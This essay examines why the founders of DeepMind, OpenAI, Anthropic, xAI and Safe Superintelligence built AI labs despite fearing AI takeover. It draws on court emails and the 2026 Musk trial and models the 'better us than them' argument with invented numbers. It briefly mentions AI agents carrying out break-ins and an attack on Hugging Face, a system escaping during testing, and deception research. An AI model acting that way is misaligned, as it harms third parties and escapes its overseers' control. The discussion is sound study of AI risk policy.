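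That sale, completed in early 2014, is the best evidence of what the founders were willing to give up. Hassabis had told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when large companies began to bid for researchers. Google had just paid $44 million for Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. But Hassabis and his co-founders required any buyer to agree that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million.

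The founders therefore gave something up because of their worries. However, the first condition guarded against misuse, and the second guarded against a powerful owner as much as against the AI, so neither was specifically about AI that escapes control. The ethics board met once, in August 2015, when Suleyman gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming" about disinformation and lost jobs. By 2017 the founders were worried enough about Google's plans for their inventions to try to break away. Google raised pay for them and their staff, and they stayed.

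Suleyman later said he saw no contradiction in building a technology whose risks worried him, because its benefits would be huge and the aim was to reduce the harm. Hope and curiosity probably explain why he and his colleagues wanted to build AGI, while their fear is more visible in the conditions they set.

### OpenAI's first emails

OpenAI has the best-documented founding of any frontier lab because Musk later sued his co-founders. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from the court case and others that OpenAI released itself. OpenAI (2024) published many of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The collection has gaps because each side chose emails that helped its case, but the founders did not write the emails as evidence for a trial.

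On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world, while the researchers would get start-up-like pay if they succeeded.

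Altman's question to Musk about whether AI could be stopped suggests he thought it might be dangerous. Three months before that email, he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He may have meant it, but Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014, and anyone who hoped for his money had a reason to sound worried. In the email, Altman named only Google as a developer to avoid, and did not say whether he thought it would be careless or just too powerful.

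His next proposal suggests that power was a large part of it. On 24 June, Altman wrote in an email (Exhibit 5 at the trial, according to The Verge, 2026) that the lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest" and said safety should be a "first-class requirement". He proposed that five people govern the lab: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. Giving five people that authority fits poorly with the aim of distributing power, but Musk replied, "Agree on all".

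Musk testified in April 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists is that Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'," according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He said he had asked Page, the co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page said that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a speciesist for caring more about people. Musk wanted to create an open-source non-profit, which he saw as the opposite of Google.

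The quarrel probably happened, since The New York Times interviewed two guests who were at the party. ABS News Service dates it to Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. If that is right, the insult came about two months after Altman's first email and at least a week after Musk had agreed to the plan, so it cannot have been the original reason for OpenAI. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk puts the argument at a birthday party in 2013, which would make Musk's story possible. Whichever date is correct, the surviving emails begin with a proposal from Altman, who did not mention Page.

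Musk was afraid of AI itself, not just of Google. In the quarrel, he told Page that the machines would destroy humanity, while Page imagined many kinds of intelligence competing until the best one won. In January 2015, before OpenAI existed, Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. He got no lab or shares in return, so the gift is good evidence that he already took the danger seriously.

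After OpenAI was founded, Musk's private emails were mostly about DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote to Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought a DeepMind win would be very bad news because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He may have meant one AI, one company or one man. In April he told an aide that the founders had created OpenAI so that AI's power would be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person".

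Fear of AI itself appears more clearly in an exchange from January 2016. Someone whose name the court removed warned Musk that giving AI away might raise the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's new chief scientist, restated the worry for his colleagues. He said that if AI's abilities jumped suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime, at least for recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

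These early emails often discuss competition for staff. In November 2015, about three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Brockman and his colleagues were offering founding researchers $175,000 a year, plus a small share in the start-ups that Y Combinator backed. They raised the salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch. According to Brockman, one member of the founding team had a spoken offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Researchers who accepted less than they could have earned elsewhere may have done so out of fear, but people also take pay cuts to work with brilliant colleagues on a problem they find exciting.

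Musk also wanted OpenAI to look like a serious competitor. When Brockman planned to announce $100 million in funding, Musk told him to make it $1 billion, to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Fortune (2024), Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million. Together, this was roughly a seventh of the announced sum.

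### Who would control AGI?

By 2017 the founders believed they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. They also saw China as a second rival. In July, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI, and commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. He thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project later.

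They then spent weeks arguing over who would own the company. Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and the others, that Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50% to 60%. Musk wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that "this will change quickly". He imagined a board that would grow to perhaps 16 members, on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

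A week later, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in an email headed "Honest Thoughts" that they did not trust this arrangement because it gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. He had said that he did not want such control, but they thought his behaviour in the negotiation suggested otherwise. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one, and for the same reason they thought it a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator.

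This is the frankest statement of fear in the OpenAI emails, and it is about a person controlling AGI, not about AGI escaping control. Sutskever and Brockman also took AI safety seriously, and in the same email they criticised experts who dismiss it because they don't really believe they will build AGI. But they were ready to give up their equity to keep working with Musk until the thought of one man in charge stopped them.

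They also discussed less noble motives. They told Altman that they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the prospect of financial return had driven their own decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed Musk harder over control. People rarely admit this to business partners, so it is better evidence of their motives than a mission statement.

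Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. OpenAI also claims, without offering a document, that he said on a call that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Musk was suing the company when it published this claim. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and he favoured tying it to Tesla, his car company. He left the board the next month.

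Brockman's reply to him that January contains the plainest private remark about extinction. He wrote that OpenAI should put more effort into safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He put this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool". Brockman seems to have believed both that AI could kill everyone and that OpenAI would benefit from being known as the lab that cared about safety.

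In its charter, which Altman sent to Musk in draft in April 2018, OpenAI responded to this worry by promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. If the founders had only wanted to win, they could have left this out. However, the promise covers only projects that share OpenAI's values, and OpenAI's leaders would presumably decide which ones do. Given how they wrote about Hassabis, it is hard to imagine them stepping aside for DeepMind.

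### Open Philanthropy's grant

In 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years. The foundation grew out of effective altruism, and most of its money comes from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. In 2012, he had explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute.

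When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it wrote that it wanted to reduce the risks from advanced AI, and that it expected most of the benefit to come from influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and governance rather than from the money itself. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties may explain why Karnofsky trusted this particular lab, though they don't make the fear less sincere.

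During the argument over ownership, Zilis told Musk that "Holden", almost certainly Karnofsky, was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not made a firm commitment. In March 2019, while Karnofsky was still on the board, OpenAI created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the non-profit.

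### What the court decided

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft had stolen a charity. The trial began in a federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued the only way to prevent this was to keep AI away from anyone trying to make money from it, but later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.

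OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had cared about beating Google, not about non-profit status, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk's emails from 2016 and 2018 partly support this. But Savitt was defending a client, and someone who believes that Google will bring disaster has good reason to want to beat it. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) covers his first day on the stand). Musk and Brockman also gave different accounts of who had recruited Sutskever, with Musk claiming a central role, according to Local News Matters.

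On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. They made no finding on whether anyone had betrayed the charity or had founded it out of fear.

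Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be difficult because the date Musk learned of the alleged harm is a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer, according to Fortune (2026). By July, another of his disputes with OpenAI had reached the same court, a separate suit in which xAI accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets about data centres, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

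### Anthropic

Amodei was at the dinner in the summer of 2015 that led to OpenAI, and by 2020 he was leading its work on GPT-3, the language model that came before ChatGPT. He disliked OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, which brought in $1 billion, because he thought it was making the lab too commercial. Five people told The New York Times that he and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out and left when this failed. An Anthropic spokeswoman denied this and said the founders decided to leave and negotiated their exit on agreed terms. About 15 of those who left started Anthropic in 2021.

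By either account, they were getting away from an existing lab. According to ABS News Service, they worried that OpenAI's new corporate partner would put commercial interests ahead of safety. DeepMind's founders had had a similar worry about Google.

They also had an older worry about AI itself. In 2016 Amodei and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, about the harm that AI systems might do by accident. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it that the vase mattered. They set aside more extreme scenarios to persuade researchers who found talk of superintelligence silly. When Anthropic introduced itself in May 2021, it described large AI systems as unpredictable, unreliable and opaque, and did not mention extinction. A collection of private emails from OpenAI's founding is public, but there is no similar public collection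 from Anthropic's, so the claim that Anthropic's founders feared a takeover in 2021 depends heavily on what they have said since.

The choice of investors by Anthropic's founders fits the claim. Tallinn led the first funding round, worth $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Both had spent years giving money to reduce existential risk. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of fraud, invested about $500 million. Investors who feared AI might have hoped that a careful lab would make it safer, but they could also get very rich if the lab succeeded, so the investments alone don't show their motives. In 2023 Anthropic accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, although its founders had left OpenAI partly over its ties to Microsoft.

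### xAI

Musk started xAI both because he feared AI could endanger humanity and because he felt wronged by OpenAI, and the earlier documents are about the second reason. In October 2022 he texted Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion after he had provided most of its early funding. "This is a bait and switch," he wrote, without mentioning any danger to humanity. Altman replied that it felt bad to him too and offered him shares.

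According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter asking for a pause. He might have wanted everyone to pause and started a lab in case they didn't, but a pause would also have given his new company time to catch up. When he introduced xAI publicly that July, he said its purpose was to understand the universe. He also argued that an AI with enough curiosity would find humanity too interesting to destroy, a theory of how to avoid a takeover that few alignment researchers would want to rely on.

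Fear of AI, distrust of Altman, injured pride and the wish to own a valuable company could all have led Musk to start xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*). His earlier gift to the Future of Life Institute is much better evidence of fear, because he had little else to gain from it.

### Safe Superintelligence

In November 2023, Sutskever and other members of OpenAI's board removed Altman, whom they no longer trusted to build AI that would benefit humanity. Under pressure from investors and staff, the board brought him back within days. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy.

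The founders announced that the company would have a single goal and product, a safe superintelligence, and that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Investors gave them $1 billion within three months, although they had no product to sell.

Sutskever's motives are easier to trace than those of most founders because both of his worries appear in emails he wrote years before 2024. In January 2016 he wrote about a sudden jump in AI's abilities and the danger of unsafe systems. In September 2017 he and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Brockman stayed at OpenAI, so this distrust did not necessarily lead to founding a new company. Still, it is hard to argue that Sutskever invented these concerns in 2024 to attract investors.

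### Would they have built the labs anyway?

Mark Zuckerberg built an AI lab without fearing AI takeover. After failing to buy DeepMind, he hired Yann LeCun to run a new lab at Facebook and offered leading researchers millions of dollars in salary and stock. In 2016 a New York Times journalist asked Musk's office about Zuckerberg's remark that Musk's fears were "hysterical". Competition with Google was enough to make Zuckerberg build the lab. Google had also started its own lab, Google Brain, before it bought DeepMind.

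Someone would therefore probably have built large AI labs even if Legg, Musk and Amodei had never worried about extinction. The fear had a clearer effect on which labs they built and on what terms. A company that only wanted to make money would not have turned down a higher offer from Facebook to get an ethics board, or promised to help a competitor finish first. Several of these arrangements broke down once the labs needed more capital than worried donors could provide. The founders also used the fear to recruit and raise money.

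The fear also helps to explain why there are so many labs. Hassabis wanted to keep AGI from becoming dangerous, Musk and Altman did not want to leave it to Google, and Amodei and Sutskever each left OpenAI after losing confidence in how Altman ran it. If the later founders had feared only the technology, they could have joined the most careful existing lab, but they started new ones partly because they did not trust the people in charge of the old ones.

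| Lab | Year | Fear stated | Best contemporary document | Other motives on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Extinction soon after human-level AI; later, misuse and Google's control | Legg's written answers of June 2011 | Curiosity, hope of benefit, money |
| OpenAI | 2015 | AGI in the hands of Google or one person; also AI that kills everyone | Altman's email of 25 May 2015; "Honest Thoughts", September 2017 | Ambition, control, financial return |
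| Anthropic | 2021 | Commercial pressure on safety; unreliable AI systems | Its announcement of May 2021, which does not mention extinction | Disagreement with Altman, independence |
| xAI | 2023 | AI that destroys humanity | Musk's text message of October 2022, which is about money and not danger | Rivalry with OpenAI, profit |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Unsafe superintelligence; commercial pressure | Its announcement of June 2024; Sutskever's email of January 2016 | Distrust of Altman, scientific ambition |

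## How does fear of AI become a reason to build it?

Many of the founders who feared AI gave much the same reason for building it. Dangerous AI was coming anyway, they thought, so careful people should build it first. This "better us than them" argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. The size of the risk depends on who builds it first.
3. We would be more careful than the others.
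4. To do useful safety research and to influence policy, we need to be at the frontier.
5. Our entry would remove more risk than it adds by making the others go faster.

If the argument is right, a careful lab can reduce the risk by building the first powerful AI itself. It can also stay close enough to the leaders to influence them, through safety methods they adopt and rules it helps shape. A worse danger seems more worth averting, so fear appears to strengthen the case for building AI, though it sometimes weakens that case.

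### Anthropic's version

The clearest statement by a developer is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic thought that AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade, and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well. It feared competition would push companies or countries to release systems they could not trust. It might have preferred the change to take centuries, but it wanted to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". It wrote that a major reason it existed was that safety researchers need to work on frontier systems: "This requires an institution which can both work with large models and prioritize safety."

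Anthropic admitted that its research involved a "difficult trade-off". The work might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far less advanced than the leading ones.

Anthropic has since stated the premise about inevitability more openly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls its position "a calculated bet". Anthropic thinks that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than developers who care less about safety. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took this to mean that Anthropic has to build powerful AI first and in the right way.

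In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, Dario Amodei (2026) describes his strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's good practices put pressure on its competitors to match them. He denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He believes his strategy can make the overall risk lower than if Anthropic did not exist. That claim is about the whole industry, so a good safety record at Anthropic alone would not establish it.

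### Will someone build it whatever we do?

In 2015 Sam Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing the manifestos of technology executives, disagrees. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He thinks technologies follow money and regulation can change where the money is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also rejects technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path whatever people choose.

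The belief that AI development is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. If the heads of five labs each expect the other four to keep building AI whatever they do themselves, all five will keep building, and each can point to the others as proof. An outside observer would see the same race whether or not an agreement could have prevented it.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the survey researcher Katja Grace (2022) lists technologies that people have held back, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and several kinds of genetic research. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have barely pursued genetic modification of humans, even though it might make those countries more competitive and no explicit agreement between them forbids it.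 A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison.

Even without deliberate restraint, people can be slow to pursue something valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

A defender of the premise can reply that restraint is harder with AI because it promises enormous profits and military power, and developers have already committed themselves to it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in October 2025 that the frontier labs had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on infrastructure for training AI, and expected them to spend hundreds of billions the next. Nobody has spent that much on human cloning. Grace's cases show that restraint is common, but not that it would be easy with AI.

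However, even if someone will eventually build powerful AI, they may not build it as soon without a new lab in the race. If a new lab brings the date forward by two years, everyone loses two years of preparation. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. Grace thinks people who worry about AI often make the mistake of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all.

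She also complains of a double standard. Some people who dismissed a slowdown as hopelessly ambitious had spent over a decade trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, and it isn't obvious that persuading several companies and governments to wait would be harder.

### Does it matter who gets there first?

If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a careful company could lose control of one just as a careless company would. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argued in Time that this breaks the analogy with an arms race, because the winner of an AI race may be the AI rather than the side that pulls ahead. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, added that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly", just as the Trojans would have gained nothing by hauling the horse through their gates more quickly.

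Amodei answered in November that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that the risk is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz grants that careless developers can make the danger much worse, but objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful developers can make it very small.

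Anthropic was less certain in 2023, when *Core views* described a range of possibilities. Safety might be easy, with existing methods already largely sufficient to prevent a catastrophe. It might be hard but achievable with a lot of work. It might also be essentially impossible, in which case nobody should build very advanced AI.

A careful developer makes the most difference to the risk of a takeover if safety is hard but achievable. If safety is easy, less careful developers will probably manage it too. If it is impossible, a careful developer can at most discover this and convince everyone to stop. Anthropic planned to do that, but warned that until very powerful systems exist, a world where safety is impossible might look like one where it is easy. Amodei promises that the company will stop if it comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei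 expects to find out in time.

### Would we be more careful than the rest?

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence each trusted themselves more than they trusted the existing labs, but they can't all have been the most careful people in the field. Someone who wants to found an AI company is also a poor judge of whether the world needs them to.

Even founders who judge themselves correctly at the start may change once they have investors and competitors. In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, Matuschak wrote that the document does not discuss anyone's incentives. He thought founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a claim that they would resist those incentives needed a long defence. *Core views* does say "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", but this refers to the company's forecast of rapid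 AI progress, not its judgement of how careful it is.

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping while promising to tackle climate change later. Even if the company is completely honest, its profits could bias it towards waiting for conclusive proof of the crisis that never comes. Karpf makes a similar point about Anthropic, which by September 2026 was preparing to sell shares to the public and, in his view, was winning the AI race. Even if Anthropic's concern is genuine, its judgement could be unreliable.

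In reply, Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks its record is mixed, because it only sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing. Anthropic's record on loss of control is mixed too. Amodei wrote in September that the break-ins by Anthropic's agents were less severe than the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. That may mean Anthropic is more careful, but there have been too few incidents to tell.

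Outside inspection would be better evidence than self-assessment. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mowshowitz reports that the labs have let evaluators in but given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

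### Does safety research need the most capable models?

Anthropic gave several reasons in 2023 for thinking that safety research needs large models. The problems that worried it most might only arise with systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having two AI systems debate each other, only work with large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it. OpenAI had reached a similar view. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023) wrote, "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models."

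Some of Anthropic's own early work suggests that researchers can learn a lot from small models. The company had begun to reverse-engineer small language models, and found a mechanism that seemed to explain much of their ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Weaker models are also safer for some experiments about takeover. To study deception, Anthropic planned to train harmful tendencies into models too weak to be dangerous, and said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm.

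Researchers could also study a large model without building one, if its owner gave them enough access. A footnote to Anthropic's *Core views* objected that the access customers get is not enough to retrain a model or examine its inner workings. That was a good objection in 2023, but it is weaker now. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, noted that Chinese labs often release open-weight models, which anyone can download, study and modify. It estimated that the best Chinese models were at least several months behind the best American ones. Outside researchers can therefore do much of this work on models somewhat behind the frontier, although Anthropic also reported that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

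Amodei recently said that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared trying to solve their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But if researchers could learn so little from the best models of 2023, Anthropic had less reason to be at the frontier that year. He could answer that a company has to reach the frontier early to be there when the models become worth studying. But he now calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight, which is a reason to study them for longer before building more powerful ones.

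The claim about influence over policy has better support. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman and Musk both endorsed the idea, and Altman adopted part of the plan. A professor without Amodei's position at the frontier would probably have got a much cooler response from them to the same proposal. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, which would do little about a system that escapes during testing. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

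### The unilateralist's curse

Too many people might start AI labs even if every potential founder were honest and wanted only what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone. If each follows her own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is optimal, because one person who underestimates the harm is enough.

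Suppose ten groups are each considering whether to start an AI lab, when another lab would do more harm than good. Each group has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its lab would help. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, so a harmful lab probably gets started even though each group is 90% likely to judge correctly. In reality, founders read the same essays and move in the same social circles, so their mistakes are likely to coincide and the chance would be lower than 65%.

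*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the related "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder has valued the item more highly than anyone else and may have paid too much. Similarly, a founder who goes ahead when equally well-informed people have declined should wonder whether she has found an opportunity or made a mistake by being the most optimistic of them.

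Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* suggests that members of a group could discuss the step first, decide together or defer to the others. However, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not support their principle. Many good things also began with one person who everyone else thought was wrong.

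The curse applies most clearly to the first lab. When Anthropic started in 2021, DeepMind and OpenAI were already trying to build AGI, so its founders could not have prevented the attempt by staying out. But they still had to judge whether another competitor would make things better or worse, and they could have made the same error in that judgement.

In *Core views*, Anthropic described how it tried to avoid speeding up other AI developers. It generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and released Claude publicly only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. In November 2026 Amodei admitted a "real tension" in his strategy, because a leading company can pull others towards safety more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

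Amodei thinks Anthropic's responsible practices have a strong influence on other AI companies. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This partly answers Matuschak, who had asked why other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. But the account is Amodei's own, and a company can copy a practice that candidates like without becoming much safer. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic is also leading its rivals in a race to superintelligence, and that it could set them a good example from second place.

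### A worked example

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Let H be the risk of an AI takeover if a new lab stays out. If the lab enters, it has a probability s of becoming the leader, and it would then lower the risk to L. Its entry also adds d to the risk in every case, because the other labs hurry. The risk after entry is

s × L + (1 − s) × H + d.

This is lower than H only if s(H − L) is greater than d.

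If H = 20%, L = 10% and s = 0.3, the lab has a 30% chance of cutting the risk by 10 percentage points, so the expected reduction is 3 points. If the lab's entry adds 1 point of risk (d = 1), the total falls from 20% to 18%. If it adds 5 points, the total rises to 22%. Entry raises the total risk whenever d is above 3 points, even though the lab is more careful than its rivals.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely enough to be sure which side of the line a real lab is on. A founder who overrates himself will probably set s too high and L too low. If his true chance of leading is 10%, the gain shrinks to 1 point.

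Amodei would say that the formula leaves out his company's influence on its rivals when it doesn't lead. If its example lowers the risk by 2 points whenever a rival leads, which happens 70% of the time, the gain grows by 1.4 points, and entry helps as long as d is below 4.4.

The table puts numbers on the three possibilities in *Core views*, using one invented set of beliefs that produces the same H and L.

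| How hard is AI safety? | Probability | Risk if another lab leads | Risk if the careful lab leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard but achievable | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| Close to impossible | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Overall | 100% | 20% | 10% |

A careful leader reduces the risk only if safety is hard but achievable. Suppose the founder becomes more pessimistic and moves 10 percentage points of probability from "hard but achievable" to "close to impossible". The risk without his lab rises from 20% to 25%, but the risk with a careful leader rises more, from 10% to 17.5%. The expected gain from entry falls from 3 points to 2.25, so he has less reason to build even though he is more afraid.

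So far the founder's only alternative to entering has been to do nothing. Suppose he could instead campaign for a halt, with a 25% chance of success, and that a halt would lower the risk to 5%. The overall risk would then be 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 20 = 16.25%, which is lower than the 18% he could achieve by entering with a d of 1 point.

He might both start a lab and campaign for a halt. If his lab left the chance of a halt at 25%, the risk would fall to 14.75%, the best result yet. But if his lab gave investors and politicians another reason to oppose a halt and cut its chance to 10%, the risk would be 16.7%, and he would have done better to campaign without a lab. With these numbers, the lab is worth starting only if the chance of a halt stays above about 13%.

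This reason for building AI therefore depends largely on whether a halt is possible. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the danger from authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If so, his disagreement with people who want a halt is mostly about politics; otherwise, the inevitability of AI is not really his reason for building it.

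### Building early to avoid a sudden jump

Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives a different argument for speed. How fast an AI system can improve depends partly on how much computing power it has. If researchers delayed AGI while manufacturers went on making chips, the first AGI would have a large stock of them, known as a "compute overhang", that it could use almost at once. The AGI's abilities might then jump too suddenly for anyone to respond. If AGI arrived early, while chips were scarce, the supply of new ones would limit how fast it improved, and people would have more time to adapt. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI therefore thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds".

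The argument depends on computing power staying limited, and OpenAI has worked hard to increase it. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* raised this objection to Altman's plans to expand the supply of chips. In a later comment on the LessWrong copy of the article, its author noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

If AGI arrives, its owner could turn over to it even the chips already in use for other work. A chip that answers customers' questions today could run an AI researcher tomorrow. This weakens one possible defense of OpenAI, which is that an overhang consists of unused computing power and OpenAI uses its chips as they arrive. Developers who use each new batch immediately may get steady progress and no jump, but the amount of hardware they could reassign to an AGI would still matter.

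One commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of Altman's post suspected from the start that the argument was a "post-hoc rationalization" of what Altman wanted to do anyway. Altman's later conduct fits that suspicion, but it could also fit a sincere change of mind or a decision that the commercial need for chips had become more important. Whatever his motive, someone who still accepts the overhang argument should want OpenAI to buy fewer chips.

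### Building before China does

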